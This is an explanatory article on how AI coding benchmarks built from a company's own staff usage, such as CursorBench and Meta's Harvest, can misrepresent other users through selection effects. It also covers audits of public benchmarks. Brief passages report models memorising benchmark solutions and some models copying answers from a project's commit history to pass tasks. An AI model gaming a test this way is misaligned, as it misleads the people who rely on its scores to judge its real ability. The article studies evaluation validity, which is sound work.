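# Selection effects in AI evaluations built from a developer's own staff usage

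## What is an evaluation built from staff usage, and why do developers make them?

A staff-usage evaluation is a test of an AI model whose tasks come from the recorded work of the developer's own employees. The main examples concern programming. Engineers use an AI coding assistant, their company records their requests and the resulting code, and some of those requests later become test questions for new models. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, ranks models on such a test, called CursorBench. Meta uses one called Harvest to help choose models for its in-house coding assistant. The practice builds on dogfooding, in which a company uses its own product in its daily work, often before release.

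Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces one of these tasks. An engineer had a program that retries a scoring job when it fails. The second and third attempts had succeeded, but the program still ended with an error reporting failure after three attempts. The engineer wrote a short complaint, pointed to about 35 lines of code and to the logs in Datadog (a monitoring service), and asked for a fix. The logs contain warnings from unrelated production services. The bug came from esbuild, a tool that translates the team's code into an older dialect of JavaScript before it runs. Version 0.20.2 mistranslated one declaration inside the retry loop, so the error from an early attempt stayed in memory and the program raised it again after later attempts succeeded.

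A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness to work on this bug. A harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a working environment. Cursor's harness lets a model read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. The model and harness together make an agent, which takes an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops, leaving the code in some final state. A session is one recorded exchange between a person and a coding agent, including the code changes it produced.

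Evaluation builders usually grade an agent's work by starting from the reference solution, the code change that people accepted in real life. Many then use fail-to-pass tests, automated checks that fail before the right change and pass after it. For the retry bug, such a test might force the first attempt to fail and the second to succeed, then check that no error comes out at the end. A model's solve rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) reports solve rates between 42.9% and 58.2% for five leading models on Harvest.

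Some requests fit this scheme badly. In another CursorBench task, an engineer noticed chat responses that repeated their opening words in longer and longer pieces. The engineer gave the agent 954 response files and asked how common the problem was. The right answer is an exact count, which the agent can reach only by finding a second form of the bug that the engineer never described.

### Where test tasks come from

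Builders of coding tests draw on public repositories, on tasks written to order, on customer usage or on staff usage.

The best-known tests use public repositories. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub and pairs each with the change that closed it. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of those problems that passed a review by software engineers working with OpenAI. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro uses the same approach for longer tasks.

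Writing new tasks for an evaluation costs more than collecting them from existing work. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 original tasks across 91 open-source repositories, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, notes that the solutions were never added to the public projects. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents another set of original tasks, with descriptions a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

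Customer usage is a newer source. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) drew 129 tasks from 20,000 anonymised records of online coding-agent traffic from June and July 2026. Microsoft's *DevBench* (Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues, 2026) used customer data less directly, taking the categories for its 1,800 code-completion problems from developer telemetry.

CursorBench and Harvest are both built from staff usage, though a reader could easily miss this about CursorBench. Cursor's technical report states that the tasks come from "actual coding sessions of our engineering team", but its public leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0 mentions only "real Cursor sessions". Epoch AI uses nearly the same phrase, and TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* refers to "production Cursor sessions". Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls Cursor "an unusually neutral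 judge" of models because it supports all the major ones, and quotes its evaluation engineer, Nate Schmidt, on how prompts "from real users" differ from those in other tests.

These phrases are not false, because an engineer at Cursor is a real user of Cursor, but most people would take them to mean customers. The technical report describes version 3 of the test, and the leaderboard's wording doesn't make clear whether version 4.0 still draws only on staff usage.

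### What developers found wrong with public tests

Cursor's first complaint about public tests is that their prompts give the model too much detail. Developers write GitHub issues for other developers, and people write more carefully for each other than for an assistant. The median prompt is 390 characters long in CursorBench, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests Cursor examined. Outside Cursor, *RealSWE* (2026) found a similar pattern in prompts from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions whose developers had agreed to public logging. In 88% of the real prompts, the user stated the problem with little or no context, compared with only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

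Public tests also concentrate on bug fixes, because many of the issues people file are about bugs. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 agent sessions from software engineers using JetBrains editors and studied the third that had at least three user messages. People asked questions about the code, planned, requested reviews, restructured code and ran things, and switched between these activities within a session.

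It's less clear how much this affects scores. Slinko and colleagues had agents solve each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks over several steps, to imitate real sessions. The cost roughly doubled, but the solve rate didn't change consistently. The experiment kept the original tasks, though, so it tested the effect of a multi-step conversation and not of a different mix of work.

Cursor also objects that public tests mostly check whether code works, while programmers also care about readability, speed and cost, and that the answers to public tests leak into training data. Such leaks are a form of contamination, which is the presence of test tasks, their answers or the code they come from in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid for tests drawn from public repositories, because AI developers train models on public code.

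### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the leading public coding test, lost its standing on 23 February 2026, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test.

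The auditors examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on some detail of implementation. One problem concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix under any other name fails.
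- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. A task from the mathematics library sympy came from a change that fixed three issues. The description covers one of them and the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its own model kept failing, where broken tests would be concentrated. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the full set of 500. Still, if an honest solver could not solve any of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

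OpenAI then checked for contamination. For every problem in the set, it used GPT-5 to prompt three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). GPT-5 had the description, the reference solution and the tests, and it varied its prompts over 15 turns to draw out details. When a model seemed to have memorized a lot, a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks, and Gemini did so for one task from the identifier alone.

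Earlier signs had appeared in OpenAI's own work. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem description did not.

These probes show that the models had seen some of the answers. They don't measure how much this raised the models' scores, although OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

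OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken as well. The top score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test in June because some models copied the solution from a project's commit history.

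OpenAI attributed the problems to the origin of the tasks. Developers write issues, code changes and tests to work with each other, often over a long discussion, and together these don't necessarily make a fair evaluation task. OpenAI proposed having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for evaluation. The two audits are therefore good evidence against using public repositories, but on their own they don't support using staff sessions. Engineers at Cursor or Meta also write code and tests for colleagues, and those tests can also be too narrow.

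### Why staff and not customers

A company that sells a coding agent would have good reason to build tests from customers' sessions, since those are what it wants to predict, but the code in them belongs to someone else. Researchers with access to such records often publish only summaries. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations with coding agents and, according to *AgentLogs* (2026), reported only aggregate figures. Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions with its Claude Code agent through a privacy-preserving analysis. Such statistics can show a company what its customers do, but a test needs the actual prompt and code.

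A session log records only what the agent looked at, not the whole project around it. Shi and colleagues therefore had to use other agents to rebuild each user's files and software environment, replay the original tool calls and compare the results with the recorded ones. They accepted 82.6% of the rebuilt workspaces, and agreement between the replayed and original results averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

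Most of this difficulty goes away when the users are staff. The employer already has the repository, the build tools and the logs, and it can agree on reusing a work session with its own employees far more easily than with thousands of customers. It can also ask them what they meant, which helps because prompts written inside a company are full of private shorthand. Jha and colleagues found that Meta's engineers mention internal tools and earlier code changes without explaining them. An outsider would struggle to tell whether an agent had done what such a request called for.

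The other attraction is speed. Meta could compare two models with an A/B test, giving each to a share of its engineers, but Jha and colleagues say a statistically significant result takes weeks, and the engineers given the worse model have to work with it in the meantime. A fixed set of tasks, like any offline test, gives a quicker answer and can be run again. Staff sessions add a steady supply of fresh tasks that resemble the company's current work, in code that outsiders have never seen. Cursor claims that its tasks avoid contamination completely, but whether they do depends on what the company's own models train on.

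### The people a score is meant to describe

None of these reasons depends on whether staff resemble other users. A test's target population is the users and tasks its score is meant to describe. For Harvest, that is mainly Meta's own engineers. For a public leaderboard like Cursor's, it is presumably the programmers who consult it to pick a model, most of whom don't work at Cursor.

A selection effect is a difference between a score and its true value in the target population, caused by how the builder chose the tasks. Suppose an agent solves 70% of bug fixes and 40% of large restructuring jobs. If 30% of the staff tasks are bug fixes and 70% are restructuring, the agent scores 49%. For customers with the opposite mix, it would solve 61%. This gap can exist even if every task is genuine and every grade is correct. Collecting more staff sessions wouldn't help, since a bigger sample would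 only estimate the 49% more precisely.

Public tests can have the same problem. *SWE-chat* uses sessions from developers who chose to log their work in public, and warns that these early adopters may not represent users of coding agents in general. Microsoft (2026) illustrates the problem with a diagram of two overlapping shapes, one for the work in a public benchmark and one for the work in a reader's own company, and labels the small overlap "predictive signal". The same diagram could apply to staff-usage tests, with work by the developer's engineers in one shape and work by its customers in the other.

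How much a selection effect matters also depends on what the reader uses the score for. If the choice of tasks lowers every agent's result by the same 12 points, the ranking is still right but the scores are too low. If it lowers some agents' results more than others', the ranking can be wrong too. The central question about staff-usage evaluations is how well an agent's score on the staff's tasks predicts its performance for people who work elsewhere.

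## How does an engineer's session become a test task?

Most recorded sessions never become test tasks. Meta began with tens of thousands of code changes that its engineers made with a coding assistant and ended with 132 tasks in Harvest. Each step removes some kinds of work more than others, so the finished test can misrepresent even the staff's own work, regardless of whether the staff resemble other users.

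Which requests become test tasks depends largely on how the company grades answers. Meta relies entirely on automated tests, so it can only keep requests that a test can check. Cursor grades with an AI agent, so it can keep vaguer requests.

### Matching a conversation to a code change

Meta's pipeline is called REAP (Relevance and Execution-Audited Pipeline). It starts from the assistant's log, which records when an engineer accepts AI-written code and that code remains in the merged change. Jha and colleagues use these records to pair each conversation with the change it produced. They then use the engineer's exact words as the prompt and the merged change as the reference solution. One prompt in Harvest, for example, includes the complaint that "the power search filter is not working properly".

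REAP matches conversations to changes one to one. If an engineer needed two conversations to produce a change, REAP drops the change, because neither conversation accounts for all of it. Harvest also keeps only single-turn conversations, in which the engineer wrote one prompt and the agent worked without further feedback. Jha and colleagues chose this limit for their case study, and they could include longer conversations if they reworked the filter that sorts requests by type.

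Both rules make grading easier, because a request refined over six messages doesn't appear in full in any one of them. But they also remove sessions in which the agent misunderstood, the engineer changed their mind, or the job was too big for one attempt. Such sessions are probably common, since about a third of all sessions in the JetBrains data had at least three user messages.

### Undoing the change in today's code

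An agent can only attempt the task if the problem still exists, so Meta has to undo the engineer's change. Builders of public tests usually restore an old version of the whole project. Meta can't easily do that, because its engineers work in a monorepo, a very large repository that holds many projects, and the tools they use with it only work with recent code. Search services cover only the latest version, command-line programs and compilers expire after 30 to 365 days, and some of the indexes that build tools need last only days or weeks.

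REAP therefore takes the current codebase and reverses the one change. In the example above, the search filter breaks again and everything else stays as it is today. The reversal fails if it conflicts with later edits, which becomes more likely as time passes, so Meta replaces tasks periodically. This presumably favours tasks from less frequently edited parts of the codebase, since changes to heavily edited files will run into conflicts soonest.

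The agent also currently starts without any edits the engineer had made but not yet committed to the shared code. Engineers often have such edits on their machines when they ask for help, because they are partway through a task. Jha and colleagues plan to restore these edits from recorded snapshots.

Reversing the change doesn't fully hide the answer. Agents at Meta can look up past changes through internal tools, so a prompt like "address the CI failure on diff D123" can lead them straight to the solution. (CI, or continuous integration, automatically tests each change.) REAP removes any conversation that refers to its own solution in this way. Jha and colleagues warn that a tool that displays the current local changes may also leak the answer by showing the reversal, which is the solution in reverse.

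### Choosing prompts and tests

REAP filters the prompts early, before the resource-intensive work of reversing changes and finding tests. It first discards automated messages, such as templates for summarising a conversation or resolving a merge conflict. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then assigns each remaining prompt to one of 17 task types, based on up to 4,000 characters of the engineer's message and none of the code. Meta decided in advance which types a test can check. REAP keeps bug fixes, new features and restructuring, and discards documentation, explanations of code and purely visual changes.

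The next step is to find tests. Meta's build system lists tests that the changed files are likely to affect, leaving out any that don't pass on current code or have failed unpredictably before. Many of these tests have nothing to do with the change, so an agent reads each one and looks for a connection beyond a similar name. It keeps a test if the engineer's change edited it, if it runs the changed code or code that depends on it, or if it is in the same test file or a directly related one.

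REAP then runs each remaining test three times on the code with the change reversed. Early runs often fail because the test machinery isn't ready, so only the third run counts. If that run fails and the log shows no known infrastructure fault, REAP classifies the test as fail-to-pass. REAP doesn't rerun the test with the change in place, because it was already passing on the current code.

Meta originally used a different order, running each candidate test once and checking relevance afterwards. Some tests failed because a machine ran out of memory or time, then passed on the next run, so they looked like fail-to-pass tests. An agent could pass such a task by doing nothing. Jha and colleagues later compared the two orders on the same pool of changes, with repeated runs at the end of both. Checking relevance first produced 132 tasks, compared with 108 for the original order.

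A typical Harvest task has one fail-to-pass test. An agent could pass that test with a narrow fix that misses what the engineer wanted. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect it to be small.

### How accurate are Meta's filters?

Two of the paper's authors checked the filters by hand. They judged 100 requests, half of which the model had accepted as testable and half of which it had rejected. Their agreed verdict matched the model's on 87. They had agreed with each other on 85 before discussing their differences, so the model did about as well as a person would. They also judged test relevance for 50 pairs of changes and tests, and agreed with the agent on 86%. Relevance was harder to judge, and they had initially agreed with each other on only 70% of the pairs.

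For selection effects, the direction of the errors matters more than the total. The model wrongly accepted 3 of the 50 requests it let through and wrongly rejected 10 of the 50 it threw out. Jha and colleagues find this reassuring, because losing a valid task makes the test smaller without making its grades less reliable. That's true of the grades, but losing valid tasks can still create a selection effect. Half of the wrong rejections were requests like "Can you add some logs", which the model mistook for requests to investigate rather than to change code. If the model is more likely to wrongly reject casually worded requests, Harvest will contain too few of them, but ten errors are too few to show whether this happens.

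The loss could also be larger than the check suggests, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected requests, and everyday traffic may not. In the sample, the model kept 47 of the 57 testable requests, or 82%. If it rejected three requests for every one it accepted in everyday traffic, then out of 400 requests it would accept 100, of which 94 would be testable, and reject 300, of which 60 would be testable. It would keep only 94 of the 154 testable requests, or 61%.

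Checking relevance first kept only about 60% as many tasks that remove dead (unused) code as Meta's original version of the pipeline, and about 84% as many feature requests. Measured against everything the engineers asked for, the loss is probably greater, at least for dead code. Deleting unused code should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so there is rarely a test that fails before the deletion and passes after it. Tests for new features often sit in new files, which are probably harder for the relevance agent to connect to the change.

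Jha and colleagues describe Harvest as a sample of testable work, "likely skewed toward cleaner, better-specified tasks", and warn against treating its solve rates as representative of all the assistant's traffic.

### How Cursor builds CursorBench

Cursor has described two ways of collecting tasks. Its researcher Sasha Rush explained one in October 2025 while answering questions about the test on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. According to the copy of the thread on frontpage, Cursor's engineers recorded real questions they were asking models, along with the pull request (a proposed code change) that contained the result. The team cleaned up these pairs and used them as the test. Rush said Cursor couldn't release the test because the tasks use the company's internal code.

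A later account, Cursor's post *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (11 March 2026), involves much less manual recording. According to the summary in *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), the data come from Cursor Blame, which traces committed code back to the request behind it. The standard command git blame shows who last changed each line of a file. Cursor extended this in version 2.4 of its editor to show whether a line came from an autocomplete suggestion, an agent or a person. Each line links to a summary of the conversation that led to it.

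These methods probably favour different tasks. Engineers who have to record questions on purpose may pick interesting ones and forget routine ones. But they can also record a question the agent got wrong, together with the pull request they eventually finished by hand. Cursor Blame doesn't depend on what engineers find memorable, but it can only trace agent-written code that somebody committed, so it misses sessions where the engineer threw all of the agent's code away.

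The team then decides what kinds of problem to include, and these decisions have changed a lot. Cursor's changelog gives the following history:

- Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and bug fixes.
- Version 3.1 added understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and code review.
- Version 3.2 added following instructions and advanced use of tools.
- Version 4.0 brought in longer problems, including investigations, managing running jobs and keeping to a design.
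- Version 4.1 revised the instruction-following problems and gave agents more time.

Some of these tasks can't come from tracing merged code alone. A plan or a code review may produce no code, and the answer to the task about 954 response files is a count. Cursor must therefore get the answers to such tasks from another source, perhaps the engineers.

*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* reports that CursorBench is refreshed every two to three months. In its technical report, Cursor says it does this because developers' use of the product changes and because the test has to stay difficult enough to separate good models. Choosing problems for their difficulty makes the test less representative of staff work. If Cursor adds long problems because agents have mastered the short ones, the share of long problems in CursorBench no longer indicates how often engineers have them. The test may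 then rank strong models better, but its average score becomes harder to interpret.

The other large difference from Meta is in grading. Meta uses AI models to select its tasks but never to grade the answers, whereas Cursor's grader is an AI agent that can accept several different solutions to the same request. Cursor therefore doesn't need to find a fail-to-pass test for every task, and a good answer won't fail because it uses an unexpected function name. But the score then depends on the grader's judgement of what an unclear request meant and whether the answer satisfied it.

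### Google's internal bugs

A company can also build a test from staff work without using AI sessions. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal issue tracker to collect 178 bugs that engineers had already fixed. The bug report serves as the prompt and the engineers' patch as the reference solution. Nobody needs to have asked an agent for help, so the set can include problems that engineers would never have given to one, although it covers only bugs.

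The filtering is much like Meta's. Each bug had to match exactly one patch, and vice versa. The researchers excluded bugs that people outside Google had reported, along with patches to files that are hard to test, such as web-page layouts and configuration. They also dropped reports containing screenshots, which their agent couldn't read, and patches of 150 lines or more. Then they checked that the tests failed before the patch and passed after it.

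Finally, they read the remaining tasks and removed those that depended on "magic constants", which are names or pieces of text that a test requires but that nobody could work out from the bug report or the code. OpenAI later found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified. Meta's pipeline has no separate check for it.

The size limit may have removed more bugs than the researchers intended. They set it at 150 lines because 90% of bug-fix patches in a broad set of Google's code were smaller than that. But in their own sample of 2,000 bugs from an earlier filtering stage, only about 40% of patches were under 100 lines. If both figures described the same patches, half would fall between 100 and 150 lines, which seems unlikely. So the limit probably removed well over a tenth of the bugs that reached that stage.

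Rondon and colleagues didn't aim for a representative sample. They argue that randomly chosen bugs are useful for comparing populations, but that a developer learns little from them about how to improve an agent. The final set contains 78 bugs reported by people and 100 reported by two automated tools, 50 from each. One tool finds problems such as memory errors, and the other finds tests that pass only when run in a certain order.

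This choice of mix strongly affects the overall result. The researchers gave their agent, which ran on the now old Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 attempts at each bug. It produced at least one patch that passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs but only 25.6% of the human-reported ones. The combined rate for all 178 bugs is 52%, which mostly reflects how many machine reports the researchers chose to include. They avoid this problem by reporting the groups separately.

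They also read the passing patches to check whether they did the same thing as the engineers' fix. For the bugs about test order, the agent had a passing patch in 68% of cases but an equivalent one in only 24%, because the test tried just one order. The gap was smaller for human-reported bugs, which are closer to the work in Harvest. The agent passed the tests on 20 of those bugs and matched the engineers' fix on 14. A different fix isn't always wrong, but these results are a reason to doubt that a patch is correct just because it passes the tests.

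### What happens to vague requests

CursorBench and Harvest both contain real requests from engineers, but they handle unclear ones in nearly opposite ways. Nate Schmidt of Cursor described two CursorBench tasks to Anthropic. In one, the whole prompt is a stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) and the word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the agent has to notice the mistake rather than act on it.

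Meta's pipeline has no rule against vague prompts. The request to fix a stack trace might well pass the task-type filter, since it is plainly about a bug, but it must also have led to a merged change after a single message, with a suitable test. A vague request therefore mostly gets into Harvest when the assistant guessed its meaning correctly the first time. If the engineer had to explain further, the conversation has more than one turn and Meta leaves it out. Jha and colleagues confirm that their pipeline drops ambiguous and underspecified requests.

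*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* reports that Cursor, by contrast, deliberately keeps its task descriptions short and vague to imitate how developers talk to agents. The *RealSWE* findings on real prompts give this some support from outside the company. But a builder who looks for vagueness can end up with too much of it, while the need for clean tests can have the opposite effect.

The tasks also differ in size, even though both companies can truthfully say that they test models on real usage. The median reference solution changes 39 lines in Harvest and 181 in CursorBench. Some of that gap must come from differences between the two companies and their code, but one would also expect a gap because Harvest keeps only jobs that an agent finished after a single message, while CursorBench adds more complex requests with each version.

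### Work that leaves no trace

Some of the engineers' work is missing from these tests however carefully the builder filters:

- **Tasks that nobody gave to an agent.** Engineers learn what their assistant does badly and stop asking for it. They may also keep delicate or enjoyable work for themselves. Neither Harvest nor the traced part of CursorBench can include these tasks. Google's set can, if the task was fixing a bug.
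- **Abandoned sessions.** An engineer gives up, decides the change isn't worth making, or moves to another tool. With no merged change, there is no reference solution.
- **Rejected output.** The engineer discards the agent's code and writes the change by hand. The change is in the repository, but nothing connects it to the original request. Cursor's older method, in which engineers recorded their own questions, could have caught some of these cases.
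- **Long conversations.** Harvest leaves out all work that took more than one message. Cursor has a separate evaluation of how models handle interruptions and feedback partway through a task, but its researchers pick the examples to provoke that behaviour, so it doesn't show how often such sessions occur or how they usually go.

Much of this work is missing because of the limits of the assistant the staff had at the time. With a stronger assistant, engineers would have abandoned fewer sessions, rejected less of its code and trusted it with more tasks. The same team doing the same job could therefore produce a different test a year later, just because its tools had improved.

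Some gaps are easier to fill than others. An abandoned session is usually still in the company's logs, so someone could go back and write the missing solution. A task that an engineer never typed into the agent isn't in those logs, so finding it means looking at other records, as Google did with its issue tracker, or asking the engineers.

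## How do a company's engineers differ from other users, and how far can that move a score?

Even if a company recovered all of that missing work, its test would accurately reflect how its own engineers use AI but might not reflect how anyone else does. Engineers at an AI developer work in unusual codebases, write to agents differently, use them far more than most people do, and give them a different mix of tasks. Researchers have measured some of these differences well, but mostly in studies of how people work that don't include test scores.

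A difference between staff and other users changes a model's score only if the model does better on some kinds of work than on others. It changes the ranking of models only if they also have different strengths.

### Languages and codebases

Nearly half of the tasks in Harvest are in Hack, a programming language that Meta developed from PHP and that few other companies use. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production* reports that 47.7% of the tasks are in Hack and 18.9% are in Python, which works out to 63 and 25 of the 132. The rest are in C++, Kotlin and other languages.

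It's unclear whether the large share of Hack raises or lowers scores. Public code contains far less Hack than Python, so models have had less of it to learn from, but Hack closely resembles PHP, which is common. Jha and colleagues report solve rates only for the whole set, not by language. If a model's solve rate were 10 points lower on Hack than on everything else, Hack's 47.7% share would lower its overall score by 4.8 points. This would matter little for choosing between models if they all lost the same amount, but the loss may vary because some developers may have trained on more PHP than others.

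The code around each task is unusual too. In Meta's monorepo, an agent has to find the right file among the code of many products and follow conventions that no public manual describes. Some of Meta's engineers write these conventions down in context files, which an agent can load before it starts. Jha and colleagues measured how much the files help, which gives a rough idea of how much in-house knowledge can affect a score. With a simple harness, the files raised the solve rate by 6.4 points, or about eight tasks. With a harness that had roughly three times as many tools, they didn't help and sometimes hurt slightly, apparently because the agent could already find the information itself.

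Much less is public about the code in CursorBench. The two tasks that Cursor reproduces as representative examples both come from running an AI product. The retry bug is in a TypeScript file that scores a model's attempts, and the 954 response files are replies from a chat assistant. Two examples can't establish the overall mix of tasks, but a company that makes an AI code editor probably does more of this work than its customers do, and much less work on payroll systems or hospital records.

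### How staff write to an agent

After reading all 132 Harvest prompts, Jha and colleagues found several habits that are rare in GitHub issues. Meta's engineers use internal names without explaining them and often ask an agent to copy an existing pattern. In one prompt, an engineer asks the agent to find every place that uses a certain type, add a new type, and follow the example of two others. In some prompts, engineers tell the agent to carry out a saved plan, or to create a code change and assign reviewers. Most prompts show at least one of these habits.

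That comparison is with GitHub issues, though, not with prompts from other companies. Engineers in any large private codebase probably ask agents to copy existing patterns. CursorBench's short prompts likewise show only that Cursor's engineers write less than people who file issues. The outside developers whose sessions are in *RealSWE* also gave little context, so staff prompts may be fairly typical in length.

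A company's engineers and other users are more likely to differ in what they leave out of their requests. The engineer with the retry bug wrote only a short complaint but attached the right logs and the 35 relevant lines of code. A customer who had just inherited the code might write an equally short message and attach nothing useful.

Familiarity can also affect the people who build the test. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber described the "curse of knowledge", informed people's difficulty in ignoring what they know when they predict the judgements of less informed people. In their experiment, people who had seen companies' actual earnings guessed what people who hadn't seen them would forecast, and the guesses leaned towards the actual figures. By analogy, an employee who reviews a colleague's prompt may think it is clear because they already know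 the feature it mentions. The experiment didn't involve software, so it makes this mistake plausible but doesn't show how often test builders make it.

### How heavily staff use agents

The best direct comparison between insiders and customers is OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). It compares how people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own workers used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. The study used automated classifiers so that no researcher read the messages. The figures below are for June 2026. A token is a short unit of text that models read and write, and a skill is a reusable set of instructions for a recurring job.

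| | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of all output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill in a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

About 28.6% of OpenAI's workers ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. Most of the outside users who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once.

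Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI's usage doesn't represent a typical organisation's. Its workers know the models well, share tips and have no usage limits. The study also includes lawyers and recruiters, so the table doesn't isolate the engineers whose sessions would go into a coding test.

Comparing only engineers gives more mixed results. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the average engineer at the company produces 99% of their output tokens with Codex. Johnston and colleagues put the share at 26.8% for the average engineer on a business plan, but that average includes many engineers who don't use Codex at all. Codex accounts for 88.3% of these outside engineers' combined output tokens. Much of the difference therefore comes from whether people use an agent, and a test built from sessions only includes people who do. The differences in parallel work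 and skills remain among active users.

Cursor's customers also vary widely in how much they use it. Gergely reports in *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that the median user generates about 700 lines of code a week with Cursor. A user at the 90th percentile generates about 9,000, and the top 1% generate 30,000 to 40,000. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, a post on Cursor's site, that the top 10% of users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens.

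Heavy users also work differently. Over four weeks, 86.6% of the most engaged group started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. More of the code the heavy users accepted was in Rust, Go and TypeScript. Cursor also found that 81% of its power users used subagents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job) on one day in June 2026, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. Cursor's own engineers are presumably closer to the top group than to the median, because they build an AI code editor, but these figures don't report them separately.

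Whether that makes them unrepresentative depends on what the score should describe. If it should describe the typical user, everyone counts equally and Cursor's engineers look unusual. If it should describe typical agent work, measured in tokens, the top tenth of users account for most of that work, and the engineers may be quite representative. The leaderboard's phrase "real Cursor sessions" fits either reading.

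The effect of heavy use on scores is harder to determine. Somebody who supervises five agents can't watch each one closely, so they might write fuller instructions or choose jobs that an agent can check for itself. Skills cause a clearer problem, because they hold instructions that don't appear in the user's message. If the test builder copies only the message, the agent gets a harder task than the original. If the builder copies the skill too, the score partly measures how good the company's instructions are.

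### What staff ask for

Software work is the largest part of Codex use in all three of OpenAI's user groups. Johnston and colleagues found that business customers concentrate more on coding itself, while OpenAI's workers do more research, business tasks and engineering operations. Some of this difference must come from staff such as lawyers and recruiters, since nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, compared with only 17.3% of active business users in the four weeks the study measured.

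Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. The mix of tasks varied between groups within the company. The pre-training team, which helps to train the models, spent 54.6% of its usage on new features, many of them for extra experiments. The security team spent 48.9% on understanding existing code, and non-technical employees spent 51.5% on debugging. A test built mostly from one group's tasks would therefore measure something quite different from a test built mostly from another's. Because the study covered only Anthropic's staff, it can't show how they differ from customers.

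The mix of tasks also changes quickly. Between February and August 2025, the share of Anthropic's internal transcripts that involved new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Among the roughly 400,000 outside sessions mentioned earlier, from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026.

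New features appear in 36.9% of the staff transcripts, while 25% of sessions in the later study consist of writing new code. These figures are hard to compare because a staff transcript could have several labels, a session in the later study could have only one, and the dates don't overlap. The difference in method could explain the entire gap.

### From a different mix to a different ranking

A test score is an average over types of task, weighted by how common each type is:

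score = (share of type 1 × solve rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × solve rate on type 2) + …

The shares depend on whose work the builder sampled, and the solve rates depend on the model. The invented example here compares a model made by the company that built the test (the house model) with one made by a rival.

| Task type | House model | Rival | Share in-house | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
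| Bug fixes | 70% | 62% | 70% | 30% |
| New features | 50% | 55% | 20% | 30% |
| Large restructuring | 35% | 48% | 10% | 40% |
| **Score in-house** | **62.5%** | **59.2%** | | |
| **Score outside** | **50.0%** | **54.3%** | | |

On the company's own tasks, the house model scores 49 + 10 + 3.5 = 62.5% and the rival scores 43.4 + 11 + 4.8 = 59.2%. With the outside shares, the house model scores 21 + 15 + 14 = 50.0% and the rival scores 18.6 + 16.5 + 19.2 = 54.3%. The house model goes from 3.3 points ahead to 4.3 points behind, although neither model has changed and every task is real.

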